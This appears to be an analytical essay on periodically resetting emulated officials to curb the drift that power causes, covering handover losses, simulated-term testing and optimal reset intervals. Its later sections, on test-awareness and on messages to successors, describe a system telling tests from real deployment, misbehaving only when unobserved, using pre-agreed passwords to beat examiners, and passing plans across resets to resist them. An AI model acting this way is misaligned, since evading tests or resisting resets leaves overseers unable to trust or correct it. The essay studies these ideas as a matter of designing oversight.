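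Running fast could make isolation worse. If a chief inspector runs at five times human speed, a ten-minute wait for a human colleague's answer lasts 50 minutes for her. She might well come to prefer the company of other emulations, and most of those nearby might be copies of herself. Human examiners who reviewed her annually would see her only once every five subjective years.

Copies could help correct some kinds of drift. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution could deal with random changes by having many systems with slightly different backgrounds judge a question independently, then following the majority. If one of twelve copies of a chief inspector has come to dislike a certain laboratory, the other eleven will outvote her.

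The method works much less well against the effects of power. Twelve copies in similar posts have the same character, receive the same deference and face the same temptations, so they are likely to change in the same direction. They might agree unanimously that the inspectorate should stop explaining its decisions. Each might then give too much weight to her eleven colleagues' agreement, even though all twelve began as the same person. Unlike a vote among the copies, a reset would remove a change they all shared, as long as it had built up in office.

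### Why the speed of change matters

A made-up example shows how much depends on the missing evidence. Suppose the chief inspector has a 1 percent chance in any week of doing an improper favour because of weaknesses she had before the scan. Holding authority immediately adds 2 percentage points, and slow change adds another point for every year since her last reset. After ten years without a reset, the weekly chance would be 13 percent. Yearly resets would keep it at or below 4 percent, but even daily resets could not bring it below 3 percent, because resets remove only the slow change.

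Now suppose she changes by the same ten points, but all in her first month. A yearly reset would then leave her at 13 percent for 11 months of every 12, and the inspectorate would lose a year of her knowledge each time for very little benefit. A board choosing an interval today would have to guess which case is closer to the truth, because the evidence comes from experiments that last minutes and histories that cover decades.

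New officials may also be at their worst in the first few weeks, while power is still exciting, and become steadier as they get used to it. A yearly reset would then keep returning the chief inspector to her most dangerous period.

Emulations would make it easier to study how power changes people than it has been in humans. Researchers could start two copies from the same snapshot, give one real authority and the other similar work without it, and compare them every month for a subjective year. If the copy with authority behaved differently from the first day and the difference didn't grow, the board would need to restrict the official's powers or choose someone else. If the copies began alike and their behavior slowly diverged, the board would have its first good evidence that a reset could help.

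## What an office forgets at each reset

Even a reset that works as intended erases useful knowledge. When the operators reset the chief inspector after a year in office, they undo all the ways the year changed her, including much of what she learned about doing the job.

### What the successor lacks

By her last day, the chief inspector knows that a laboratory on the coast bought three fermenters and has only two on its floor. Her successor will know this only if somebody wrote it down. Facts are the easiest loss to repair, because an emulated office could keep every file, message and recording from the year and search them in seconds. It would mostly lose things that nobody thought worth recording, such as a remark in a corridor that made sense only two months later.

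Skill is harder to pass on. After a year of interviews, she may be able to hear when a laboratory director is reciting a rehearsed answer without being able to explain how, an example of tacit knowledge. She could leave her successor a tip, such as repeating a question an hour later, but the successor would need practice to use it as well as she did. She loses only what she learned in office, since the snapshot contains the skills she had before the scan.

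When operators reset an emulated official, she forgets the working relationships she has formed since the earlier state, but the people she worked with still remember them. A handover record can list her contacts and which of them are reliable. Even so, an official who argued with her all spring and came to trust her now has to deal with someone who doesn't remember him.

Some promises can't be recorded. Suppose an official persuaded a technician to talk by promising that his name would never appear in any file. If she writes his name down for her successor, she breaks the promise, and if she doesn't, her successor may expose him by accident. Formal promises would survive a reset better, particularly if the law treated them as promises of the office. Even so, witnesses might hesitate to rely on a promise that the official will forget at the next reset.

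The record would also contain the reasons she gave for her decisions, though probably few of her doubts or of the options she rejected. Her successor has an advantage over any human newcomer because she thinks the same way, and can often work out why her predecessor closed a case by looking at the same evidence. But she will also have the same bad ideas. If her predecessor spent March on night visits that found nothing and annoyed people, the successor is likely to think of night visits too, and to find them just as promising. Whoever writes the record can therefore leave out much of how she thinks, and should use the space for what she tried and gave up.

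### What turnover costs human organisations

Nobody has measured what an office loses when an official is reset, so the nearest evidence comes from organisations that lose people. In Brazil, a new mayor can replace many of those who run the local schools. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compared municipalities where a new party had narrowly won the mayor's office with others where it had narrowly lost. Small accidents decide close elections, so the two groups should be similar in most other ways. After a change of party, test scores in municipal schools were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 47th or 48th. Local schools outside the mayor's control showed no effect, which makes staff changes a more likely cause than a general disturbance in the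 town.

In slides on an earlier version of the study, Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2018) reported that politicians appointed 60 percent of the headmasters in municipal schools and that a third of the teachers had temporary contracts. Their paper *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption* reports that, among municipal employees more widely, the share of new employees was 11 percentage points higher where a new party had taken over, and that the hiring happened within the first few months. Gallegos (2023) reproduced the main result for schools in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, with only minor differences in the calculations.

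The Brazilian figures probably overstate the harm done by a reset in one respect. The headmasters a new mayor appoints may be worse than the old ones as well as less experienced, but a reset official is exactly as able as her predecessor was when she started.

The loss was much larger in an aircraft factory. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, used Lockheed's own records of the labour that went into each of the 250 L-1011 airliners it built between 1970 and 1984. At first the workers got faster, as people usually do with practice. The 112th plane took 226,000 hours of direct labour, about a sixth of what the first had taken. After that the hours went up again, and they were still rising when production recovered from a slump. The usual model of learning, in which a firm's experience is simply the number of planes it has built, can't explain this. Benkard therefore allowed experience to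 fade:

this month's experience = *δ* × last month's experience + planes built last month

He estimated *δ* at 0.96, which means that about 61 percent of the experience the firm had at the start of a year remained at the end. He also estimated that doubling experience would cut the labour needed for a plane by 35 to 40 percent. Together, these estimates imply that after a year without building anything, Lockheed would have needed roughly 36 to 44 percent more labour for its next plane.

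Individual mechanics may have forgotten very little. Lockheed laid people off when orders fell and often couldn't get them back. Its union contract also let senior workers move into vacant jobs or displace junior colleagues, so a single opening could shift as many as ten people, each of whom had to learn a new task. Benkard could not separate the effects of layoffs and job changes from ordinary forgetting, but he did find that experience was surprisingly specific. When Lockheed began to build a shorter version of the airliner in the same plants, only about 70 percent of the production tasks seem to have overlapped. The chief inspector's long career before the scan may overlap no more than that with the work of her new post.

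How much an inspectorate loses at a reset would depend on how much of its work, like assembling aircraft, improves with repetition. Taking samples and searching a building both improve this way, so an office that reset all its inspectors at once might be worse at them for months. Deciding which laboratory to visit next depends more on facts, which an inspector can look up.

### Who gains influence when officials leave

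Term limits in American state legislatures are a closer match in one way, because they force out good and bad members alike on a fixed date. Fifteen states had them when Niemi and Rulison reviewed the research in *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (2011). Turnover could be very high, and in 2001, 84 percent of the members of Michigan's upper house were new to it. Yet researchers had found no clear evidence that term-limited legislatures passed better or worse laws. The legislative process became more chaotic, but bills in California became broader and more complex, perhaps because members relied more on their staff to draft them.

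Influence did shift, however. Legislators and experienced observers in term-limited states thought that governors and civil servants had more say over policy than their counterparts elsewhere did, and legislatures supervised government agencies less closely. *The effects of term limits on state legislatures* (Carey, Niemi and colleagues, 2006), based on a 2002 survey of legislators in all 50 states, also reports a shift towards the executive, at the expense of party leaders and committee chairs. An earlier book, Carey, Niemi and Powell's *Term Limits in State Legislatures*, identifies the gainers as governors "and possibly legislative staffers". Much of this evidence is people's impressions of who has power, but the impressions agree, and the shift is easy to explain, since new members have to ask others how things work.

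It is less clear whether lobbyists gain, because new members need their information more but lobbyists lose the members they already knew. Strickland and Crosson (2022), in *K Street on main*, used 28 years of lobbying contracts from every state to measure how often different clients shared the same lobbyist, on the assumption that lobbyists with many clients are mainly selling access to people they know. Higher turnover and term limits were each associated with less sharing. The pattern is a correlation, and it has exceptions. The Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Evaluating the Effects of Term Limits on the Michigan Legislature* concludes that the state's limits, the strictest of the fifteen, failed to break up cosy relationships with lobbyists.

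Resets would bring the inspectorate the drawback of turnover with much less of the benefit. The successor needs outsiders' information as badly as a new legislator does, but the industry's lobbyist does not have to get to know a new person. He learned how to persuade her in earlier meetings that she no longer remembers.

### How much a good handover can save

Hospital doctors hand over unfinished work at the end of every shift. In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), Amy Starmer of Boston Children's Hospital and her colleagues tested a standard handover procedure across 10,740 admissions in nine hospitals. They trained junior doctors to use it and observed their handovers. Medical errors fell 23 percent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell 30 percent, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100.

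The researchers compared the same hospitals before and after the change and did not assign the programme at random, so something else may have improved at the same time. Harm that the doctors couldn't have prevented stayed about the same, which makes it less likely that the patients had simply become easier to treat. Only six of the nine hospitals individually showed a significant drop in errors, and the training may have made doctors more careful in general. The spoken handovers took 2.5 minutes per patient, about the same as before. At that rate, a chief inspector would need about 17 hours to hand over 400 open cases, less than 1 percent of a 2,000-hour working year.

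MDedge's *Inpatient handoff program reduced errors* lists the five parts of the procedure: how ill the patient is, a summary, a to-do list, what might go wrong and how to respond, and a "synthesis by receiver", in which the incoming doctor restates what she has heard. An office could put the first four in a written record. The fifth would require predecessor and successor to run at the same time, so for an hour or two there would be two chief inspectors, one of whom knew that her run was about to end. The overlap would catch misunderstandings that no document could, but it would also give the predecessor her best opportunity to plead for a favourite policy or for more time.

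A first reset would probably disrupt an office less than an ordinary change of chief. The successor already understands her own filing system and shorthand, and nobody has to wonder whether she can do the job. But her memories stop at the snapshot, whereas a human newcomer has lived through the intervening years and can usually telephone the person she replaced. If every reset uses the same snapshot, each successor has more to catch up on than the last.

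### The briefing that fills the term

In the online discussion of the scientist whose operators reset him every hour, one commenter pointed out that catching up on past runs would eventually leave no time for work.

Suppose each term lasts 100 hours and adds one hour of essential reading for every later term. In term *n*, the official reads for *n* − 1 hours and works for the remaining 101 − *n*. She spends half of the 51st term reading, and all of the 101st. Over the first 100 terms, she works for 5,050 of 10,000 hours.

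Longer terms delay the point at which essential reading fills a whole term, but they don't prevent it. If each term lasts 200 hours and adds two hours of essential reading, the official still spends the entire 101st term reading, though that term comes after twice as much subjective time as it would with 100-hour terms.

Somebody will therefore have to summarise the past terms. The inspectorate could cap the whole briefing at ten hours and divide it equally among them. Or it could give the latest term an hour, the one before it half an hour, and keep halving for each earlier term, so the total would never reach two hours. The table shows what the official would read under each method at the start of her 101st term.

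| Method | Total reading | On the latest term | On the term ten back | On the first term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No summaries | 100 hours | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Ten hours, shared equally | 10 hours | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Half as much for each older term | just under 2 hours | 60 minutes | 7 seconds | nothing |

At 250 words a minute, six minutes is 1,500 words and seven seconds is about 30. The halving method suits work in which old business seldom matters, which is probably true of most open cases. It works badly for old promises, or for a strange rule that a predecessor introduced after an accident. An official who can't find the reason for such a rule may well abolish it.

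Errors can also build up if each official summarises the summary she received. If every rewriting preserves 90 percent of what matters, only about 35 percent is left after ten rewritings and 12 percent after 20. Going back to the original files each time would prevent this, but somebody would have to read them. Extra copies of the chief inspector could do so, with each copy reading the files of one old term and answering questions about it. The chief inspector could also search the archive herself whenever a case came up. Neither method helps with things she doesn't know she should ask about, so she would still need a short briefing on where to look.

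### Where the memory goes, and the power with it

Each way of reducing the loss leaves somebody other than the chief inspector in charge of what she knows.

A snapshot taken after training, as Shulman suggested for ordinary workers, is the most promising way to preserve tacit skill, because the successor could start out remembering her practice on old cases. He also imagined teaching thousands or millions of copies by different methods, testing them all and using the best performers as the template for the next generation. An inspectorate that did this might produce a very good inspector, but it would also give great influence to the people who wrote the course and marked the tests. If the marking rewarded caution towards large companies, the best performer out of a thousand would probably be very cautious towards them, and every successor would start as a copy of her.

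Participants in the same online discussion suggested going further and editing the scientist's memory directly, so that he kept only some of it. Operators who could do this might let the chief inspector keep her memories of open cases but remove those of her friendships with laboratory directors. But a single memory may contain both a fact about a laboratory and a favour she has come to expect. Whoever chose what to remove would have more power over her than any briefing writer, and she'd have no way of noticing what they had done.

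If twelve copies were reset in turn, one each month, the group would remember recent cases, but no copy would remember why a rule was made five years ago. The copy in her twelfth month would also have the most influence, since she would know the most, and she would have had the longest time to change.

Permanent staff remember much further back. Niemi and Rulison thought that term limits might disrupt executives less than legislators, partly because executives have a relatively large staff even in small cities. Staff could help the chief inspector in the same way. A deputy with nine years in the building could tell her on her first morning which cases were urgent, which directors lied and why nobody did night visits any more. After a few resets, he might be running the inspectorate. He has had nine years of deference and useful friendships, so the danger of slow corruption would have shifted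 from her to him, and there is no snapshot of him to restore.

Legislatures with term limits also run training programmes, which have grown longer and broader. Niemi and Rulison judged that the programmes had reduced the damage somewhat but might not make up for lost experience. An inspectorate could do the same, with outside teachers who do not work for the deputy, but the teachers would then gain some of the influence he lost.

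The retired predecessor is the only adviser who could supply nearly everything the office forgets. She remembers the promise to the technician and the sound of a rehearsed answer, and she can explain her reasons in terms her successor finds natural. She is also the most dangerous adviser, because her advice would reflect any change that a year in power had caused in her. Strickland and Crosson cite research showing that former Senate staff who had become lobbyists lost, on average, more than $180,000 in lobbying revenue when the senator they used to work for left office. A retired chief inspector would never suffer that loss, because the person she knows best would always be in office. The inspectorate could limit her to answering written questions and let the staff and outside reviewers read her answers. That would preserve facts and reasons, but she could teach very little skill that way.

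All of these arrangements still require someone to write the briefing. In the 101st term of the example, if the ten hours of reading are divided equally among the past years, the writer has 1,500 words for each year and can leave out everything else. A deputy could protect a policy without lying by describing its successes on the first page and putting the complaints in an appendix that the official wouldn't have time to read.

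The chief inspector could check the briefing by choosing 20 of her 400 cases at random and reading the complete files. If the writer had distorted a tenth of the cases, she would have an almost 90 percent chance of finding at least one. But a writer who cared about only one friend's laboratory would need to distort only one case, and the inspector's chance of finding it would be 5 percent.

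## Testing a saved state and choosing how long it may serve

An appointments board would have to decide whether the chief inspector's snapshot is fit for office and how long each run from it may last. The two decisions depend on each other, because examiners who had watched copies of her for a month would know little about how she would behave in the eleventh month of a year-long run.

### What examiners can do with copies

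Examiners can start a new copy of an emulation from the snapshot for every test, so no copy remembers an earlier test. A human candidate who has turned down one staged bribe will be suspicious of the next stranger who offers her money. Examiners of an emulation can also change one detail at a time. If a hundred copies refuse money from a laboratory director, the examiners can replay the scene with an old friend as the director, or with the chief inspector short of sleep, and find out which change makes some copies accept.

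Shulman gave little detail about his psychological tests, staged situations and software inspections. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how testers could investigate a person's real motives if they had unlimited digital copies of her. They could hold many thousands of conversations with her, each with a different partner, some very stressful and others very relaxed. They could give copies drugs or alter the simulated chemistry of their brains. Some copies could spend years in an artificial environment while the testers watched how they changed. Throughout, people or trained software would monitor the copies' brain activity for signs of lying. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the conversations and simulations alone should give an excellent understanding of a person's goals. That seems plausible for her ordinary goals, but less so for a weakness that appears only when she has real power.

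The most informative test for the chief inspector would be a whole simulated term. A copy would believe she had taken office, and she would receive cases, staff, a handover record and a year of people deferring to her. The examiners could then measure how much she had changed from the snapshot. djbinder estimates that a subjective year would cost about $70 million at present-day prices, so a thousand simulated terms would cost about $70 billion, not including the simulated laboratories. The examiners might also have obligations to the copies.

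### Why short terms are easier to test

Examiners need to know how the chief inspector will act after whatever has happened to her since the snapshot, and the number of possible histories grows very quickly with the length of her term. Even if there were only ten kinds of working day, a five-day week could go 100,000 ways, and a month of 20 working days could go 10<sup>20</sup> ways. Most of those histories would probably lead to the same conduct, so the examiners would not have to simulate them all. But they would have to guess which ones matter, and that gets harder as the term gets longer. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that frequent resets let testing focus on "shorter inputs".

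If the examiners have run copies of the official through simulated three-month terms, and the operators reset her every three months, she never serves for longer than the examiners have tested. If she serves for a year, nobody has seen how she behaves in the last nine months. Each reset restores the same snapshot, including any fault in it, so the examiners have to find the fault before she takes office.

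The handover record is a weak point in this arrangement because it is part of what each successor experiences and differs every term. Examiners who approved the snapshot in the first year never saw her read a summary of 20 later years. The inspectorate could give each new record to a few test copies before the successor reads it, and check whether it changes how they handle familiar cases. This could also catch a deputy's slanted summary, if the slant was strong enough to change the copies' decisions.

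### When the official suspects a test

An official who plans to misuse her office has good reason to behave well until she is sure that her power is real. Resets make it harder for her to be sure. A test copy and the serving chief inspector both start from the same snapshot, so neither remembers any tests, and if the staging is good enough, their first mornings are identical. If a thousand copies live through that morning in a simulation and one does in the real inspectorate, each should conclude that she is almost certainly being tested.

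*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyses this idea for AI systems whose aims may conflict with those of the people deploying them. The deployers simulate a task and make the system forget, so that it can't tell whether the current task is real. Testing can then expose a bad system before deployment and restrain one that gets through.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) points out that if a system has a fixed chance of misbehaving in each test, its chance of escaping notice falls exponentially with the number of tests. If the chief inspector took a bribe in 1 percent of situations, she would have a 37 percent chance of passing 100 tests but only a 0.7 percent chance of passing 500.

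A calculating official would misbehave less often than that. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a case with 1,000 tests that perfectly resemble deployment. In the simplest version, the system gains nothing from behaving well and gets nothing if it fails a test. Its best plan is to misbehave with a probability of 1 in 1,001 each time, which gives it about a 63 percent chance of failing at least one test. If it passes them all, it follows the same plan in deployment and behaves properly 99.9 percent of the time. If it values good behaviour at more than about a thousandth of what it would gain from misbehaving, its best plan is never to misbehave.

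These results hold only if the official cannot tell the real office from a simulated one. A chief inspector who knows that no simulation has lasted more than three months will know in the fourth month that the office is real, and can wait until then to misbehave. This is another reason to keep the reset interval within the tested period.

Some situations are hard to fake even briefly. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of a very large number shown with its two prime factors. Anyone with a computer can check the multiplication, but testers may be unable to find the factors, so a system could behave well until somebody showed it the answer. More simply, a corrupt candidate could agree a password with an accomplice before the scan. Every copy of her would recognise it, but the examiners could not include it in a test unless they found out what it was.

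*AGI and Lock-in* suggests supervising a system closely whenever it meets a situation that nobody could have tested, and using tools that read its thoughts. If an official keeps working out whether she is in a test, apparently so that she can act differently if she isn't, that is a strong warning sign. With good enough tools, examiners might also change a copy's beliefs directly so that she thought the test situation was real. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also argue that testers at least as capable as the official would notice the same giveaways she would, and could remove them. Copies of the chief inspector would be well qualified to do this, though copies of a corrupt candidate might help her pass.

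The uncertainty could also slow an honest official's response to a real emergency. If she thinks a report of a leaking virus store is probably another exercise, she may take longer to decide to wake a minister at night.

### Rare faults and false alarms

Even perfectly staged tests cannot rule out rare misconduct. Suppose a thousand copies each complete a simulated term without any serious misconduct. The examiners can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 0.3 percent per term, since a higher rate would probably have produced at least one case. A rate just under that limit would be excellent for a single chief inspector, but with a thousand copies in office it would mean about three cases every term. The estimate also applies only to situations like the ones the examiners staged.

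When corruption is rare, a sensitive test also flags many honest people. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review of lie-detector tests for the US government, illustrates this with an imaginary group of 10,000 employees that includes ten spies. The review assumes a test more accurate than the evidence supports for real polygraphs. If examiners set the test to catch most spies, it catches eight, but 1,598 loyal employees also fail. If they set it to avoid false alarms, only 39 loyal employees fail, but eight of the ten spies pass.

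An inspectorate with a thousand copies, one of them corrupt, would face the same choice in its yearly examinations. At the more sensitive setting, about 160 honest copies would fail, and the corrupt one would still have a one-in-five chance of passing. With a moving baseline, each of the 160 would lose a year of useful experience, and a corrupt copy that passed could become the new snapshot. With a fixed baseline, the operators would reset every copy regardless of the results.

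The board can't avoid the problem when it approves the original snapshot, but examiners who had doubts about a snapshot could put more copies through longer and harder simulations. Repeating the same test would help much less, since a candidate who knows how to beat it will probably beat it every time. As the National Research Council notes, doctors often follow an imperfect screening test with a more accurate one, but no such follow-up exists for the polygraph. The council also warned that too much faith in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax their other security measures. An inspectorate might make the same mistake with a snapshot that had passed a thousand tests.

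### Balancing lost work against growing harm

If the examiners approve the snapshot, the board still has to choose an interval within the tested period. Short terms waste time because each successor has to learn what has happened, while long terms allow more drift. The board can use a simple model to balance the two, although all the numbers used here are invented.

Let *T* be the number of days between resets. Each reset costs *L* days of reading in, and each of those days would otherwise have produced work worth *v*. The harm she does per day starts at zero and grows by *h* every day, so on day *t* it is *ht*. Over a whole term the harm adds up to *hT*²/2. Dividing the cost of reading and the total harm by the length of the term gives

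average daily cost = *Lv*/*T* + *hT*/2

The first part falls as terms get longer and the second part rises. The total is lowest where a slightly longer term would add as much harm as it saved in reading, which happens when *Lv*/*T*² = *h*/2. Solving for *T* gives

best interval: *T* = √(2*Lv*/*h*)

At that interval, reading and harm cost the same amount, and the total is √(2*Lvh*) a day.

Suppose reading in takes 10 days, a day's work counts as 1, and *h* is 0.001, so that after 100 days the official does harm worth a tenth of a day's work every day. The best interval is then about 141 days, and the combined loss is about 14 percent of a day's work. If reading in takes 40 days, the best interval doubles to about 283 days and the loss doubles to 28 percent. Under a fixed baseline, the growing backlog of reading would push the inspectorate toward longer intervals. All these days are subjective,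 so at five times human speed a 141-day term would last about four calendar weeks.

The board could miss the best interval by a wide margin and lose little. With 10 days of reading, an interval half or twice the ideal length would raise the combined loss from reading and harm only from 14 to about 18 percent of the value of her work. With a yearly reset the loss would be 21 percent, and with a monthly one 35 percent, nearly all of it from reading. However, the board may not know *h* even to within a factor of 100, because there is so little evidence on the speed of drift. With 10 days of reading, no interval makes the office worthwhile once *h* exceeds 0.05. If *h* were 0.1, the best interval would be 14 days, and the loss would still exceed the value of her work.

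Constant harm that begins on her first morning would not change the best interval, because resets cannot reduce it.

If an official changes only in her first month, the board may do better not to reset her at all. Suppose the harm she does each day rises steadily to 0.3 of a day's work over those 30 days and then stays there. Each reset saves the public about 4.5 days' work in total but requires 10 days of reading.

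### What computer engineers learned about restarting

Engineers have been solving a similar equation since the 1970s. Long computer jobs used to fail halfway through, so operators saved their progress at intervals called checkpoints. Saving too often wasted machine time, and saving too seldom meant repeating a lot of work after a crash. Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, showed that the best interval is roughly

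√(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

On an IBM machine he knew, saving took 15 seconds and jobs ran an average of 14.72 hours between failures, so the best interval between saves was about 21 minutes.

The formula for the interval between saves has exactly the same form as the one for the official's interval. *Checkpointing vs. Migration for Post-Petascale Machines* (2009) gives the share of time lost as *C*/*T* + *T*/(2*μ*), where *T* is the interval, *C* is the time needed to save and *μ* is the average time between failures. On average, a crash comes halfway through an interval and destroys half an interval's work. If saving took 10 days and crashes came every 1,000 days, the best interval would be 141 days, as in the inspector's case. But Young's operators save their recent work to keep it, while operators who reset an official discard that work deliberately.

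Young also assumed that operators notice a failure almost immediately, but nobody can assume that about corruption. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) studies errors that stay hidden for a while. The latest checkpoint may already contain such an error, so restoring it may not help. One solution is to keep several old checkpoints, and another is to check the program immediately before each save, as examiners would under a moving baseline. Aupy and colleagues could guarantee a clean checkpoint this way because they assumed that the check would reveal any error, an assumption that no examination of a person justifies.

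An inspectorate with a moving baseline should therefore keep its old snapshots. If corruption took two years to come to light on average, and the inspectorate kept only the last five yearly snapshots, the chance that all five were already corrupt would be up to about 14 percent, according to a formula from the same paper. This assumes that corruption is equally likely to be exposed at any time, however long it has lasted. Keeping the original snapshot permanently would ensure there was always a clean one to return to, though the restored official's knowledge would be badly out of date.

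"Software rejuvenation" is closer to the purpose of a reset. Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995), in *Software rejuvenation*, defined it as stopping a program in an orderly way and immediately restarting it in a clean state, before anything has gone wrong. They used it at the American telephone company AT&T, including on a system that collected billing data. Long-running programs often get worse over time, for example because they fail to release memory they no longer need. A restart clears the accumulated problems but leaves the underlying fault, so they start to build up again. A reset would likewise clear the effects of flattery on an official but leave the character that makes her vulnerable to it.

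Engineers can often get the benefit of a restart without losing any work. Garg, Huang and colleagues, in *Minimizing Completion Time of a Program by Checkpointing and Rejuvenation*, combined the two methods by saving a program's progress and then immediately restarting it. This works because the checkpoint holds the program's own data, while the deterioration builds up in the operating system around it. The chief inspector's knowledge and her drift may be stored in the same memories, so her operators could not count on removing the drift without losing some of the knowledge.

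Partial restarts have a similar limit. *Optimizing System Quality of Service through Rejuvenation for Long-Running Applications* (2018) distinguishes a full restart, which returns a system to its original condition, from a much less demanding one that leaves it as worn as before. An inspectorate that reset its emulated officials only to last month's snapshot would spare them nearly all the catch-up reading but keep nearly all their drift.

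*Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation* (Dohi, Goseva-Popstojanova and Trivedi, 2000) works out when a regular restart makes sense. In its model, a program runs safely for a while and then enters a worn state in which it may fail. If its risk of failure then keeps rising, there may be a best time to restart it. If the risk stays constant or falls, the operators should either restart it as soon as it becomes worn or make no precautionary restarts. The model assumes that the operators can see when the program has become worn. A board would find it much harder to see when an official had begun to change, and a fixed interval is partly a way to manage without that knowledge.

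### Crossing a line

Harm may not grow smoothly. An official might do her job well until her loyalties have shifted so far that she does one disastrous thing, such as warning a weapons laboratory about a raid. The board would then care less about average harm than about the chance that she ever does such a thing. Dohi and colleagues mention a similar model of software ageing, in which random shocks add up until the system fails.

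Suppose her values follow a random walk, with many small changes in unpredictable directions. The standard deviation after one year is 1 unit, and the line is 3 units from the start on one side. The standard deviation grows with the square root of time, so after ten years it is about 3.2. A distance of 3 is therefore extreme for a one-year run but ordinary for a ten-year run.

The chance that she reaches the line within *T* years is twice the chance that she is beyond it at the end, because a random walk that reaches a line is equally likely to finish on either side. Over ten years without a reset, she has about a 34 percent chance of crossing. Over one year the chance is only 0.27 percent, so if she is reset every year, the total chance over ten years is about 2.7 percent.

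A single reset after five years would hardly help. Each five-year run would have an 18 percent chance of crossing the line, so the chance that at least one of the two crosses it would be 33 percent. For this kind of drift, the board gets most of the benefit of resetting only when terms are much shorter than the time the drift usually takes to reach the line.

A random walk has no preferred direction, but the pressures of an office probably do. If the office also pushes her towards the line by *m* units a year, the chance of crossing during a term of *T* years becomes

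Φ((*mT* − 3)/√*T*) + *e*<sup>6*m*</sup> Φ(−(*mT* + 3)/√*T*)

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The table uses this formula to give the chance of at least one crossing in ten years. Its inputs are as invented as those of the cost model.

| Time between resets | No push | Push of 1 unit a year | Push of 4 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resets | 34% | 99% | over 99% |
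| 5 years | 33% | 99% | over 99% |
| 2 years | 16% | 86% | over 99% |
| 1 year | 2.7% | 30% | over 99% |
| 6 months | 0.04% | 0.7% | 88% |
| 3 months | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.2% |

A push of 4 units a year would take her to the line in about nine months even without any random changes. With yearly resets, she would cross it in about seven out of every eight terms. Repeating those resets for a century would give almost no protection, because each successor would go wrong in the same way at about the same time. Quarterly resets would nearly eliminate the danger, but they would take 10 days of reading out of every 91, or about 11 percent of her time. If the reading grew to 40 days, it would take 44 percent, and the board might have to choose between resetting her often enough to be safe and leaving her enough time for inspections.

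The number of copies matters too. One chief inspector with no push has a 0.27 percent chance of crossing in a year. If a thousand copies drifted independently, nearly three would cross in an average year, and the chance of at least one crossing would be 93 percent. Yearly resets may therefore be too infrequent for a large inspectorate, even if they seem very safe for a single official.

Simulated terms could help the board find out which column it is in. If 100 copies each served a simulated year, their average movement would clearly reveal a push of 1 unit, since random changes would typically shift the average by only about 0.1. A rare crossing is much harder to find, because with no push, 100 simulated years would probably not include one. The examiners should therefore measure how far and in which direction all the copies moved, as well as count the ones who did something terrible. They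 would find the push only if the simulated staff, directors and ministers put as much pressure on her as the real ones would.

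## Whether officials would try to inform or influence their successors

A short reset interval limits how far the chief inspector can change from her vetted state during one run, but her plans can outlast that run. If each run passes a plan to the next, the plan can develop for decades. How likely this is depends on what an official would want to tell her successor and whether the successor would go along with the plan.

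### Why an official would leave a message

Most messages to successors would probably be helpful. Since Ronald Reagan left office in 1989, outgoing American presidents have written a private letter to the next president, and the published letters mostly offer good wishes and mild advice. A chief inspector who trusted a supplier's certificates for months before finding they were worthless would want to spare her successor the same mistake, and the handover record exists to pass on such warnings.

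She might also want to protect a policy. Suppose she has stopped warning laboratories before she visits them, and expects their owners to press her successor to bring the warnings back. She could slant the handover record in favour of surprise visits, as a deputy might. But even an honest record can pass on some of the drift that the reset was meant to remove. Drift feels much like learning to the official it affects, so if her judgement has shifted, she will sincerely recommend her new opinions.

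An official might also want to expose wrongdoing. If a minister pressed her to drop an investigation and nobody else heard the conversation, only the minister will remember it after the reset, so telling her successor would be a public service.

Finally, she may want to escape future resets. She might have grown attached to her memories, or decided that her work was too important to interrupt. Even this motive isn't always corrupt. If she discovered that the operators reset her early whenever her work came close to one of their friends, the version of her that the examiners approved would want her to stop them.

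An official who calmly accepts her own reset may still care a great deal about what she leaves behind. Shulman compared a willing emulation to a soldier who would give her life again and again, provided that other copies could take up her projects and commitments. A chief inspector's successor has the commitments the inspector made before the scan but doesn't know about those she made in office. If the inspector agreed to the reset on the condition that her successor could take up her commitments, she has a particular reason to pass on the later ones.

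### Whether a good official would turn against resets

In the online discussion of the scientist whose operators reset him every hour, one participant asked what would happen if he decided he disliked being reset and passed on a plan to prevent it. Even a man as good as Gandhi might object. The reply was that the operators should start with someone who is willing to be reset and will stay willing for at least an hour.

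This is a reasonable answer for one run. Someone who sincerely accepts an arrangement at nine o'clock will usually still accept it at ten. But the operators repeat the hour many times, and another participant pointed out that a refusal could eventually emerge even if it was very unlikely at the start. If the scientist had a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning against resets in each run, the chance of at least one refusal in a thousand runs would be 63 percent. With hourly resets, a thousand runs would take about 42 subjective days.

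Longer terms mean fewer runs, but they also give the official more time in each run to change her mind. If the chance of refusal grew in proportion to the length of the term, the number of refusals per subjective year would be the same whatever term the board chose. Short terms would make refusals less frequent if resentment took time to build up, which seems likely. They wouldn't help with an official who objects to resets as soon as she thinks carefully about them, and the board would have to find her before the first term.

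If runs could not communicate, a refusal would affect only one term, because the next run would begin willing again. But if a rebellious run can leave a message, she may influence every run after her. Suppose each successor who receives the message passes it on with probability *r*. On average it will reach 1/(1 − *r*) successors. That is two successors if half of them pass it on, and 20 if 95 percent do, which would be 20 years of chief inspectors serving one year each. The original person therefore has to be someone who would stay willing through an hour or a year in office, and also after hearing whatever her predecessors tell her.

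### Vinge's story

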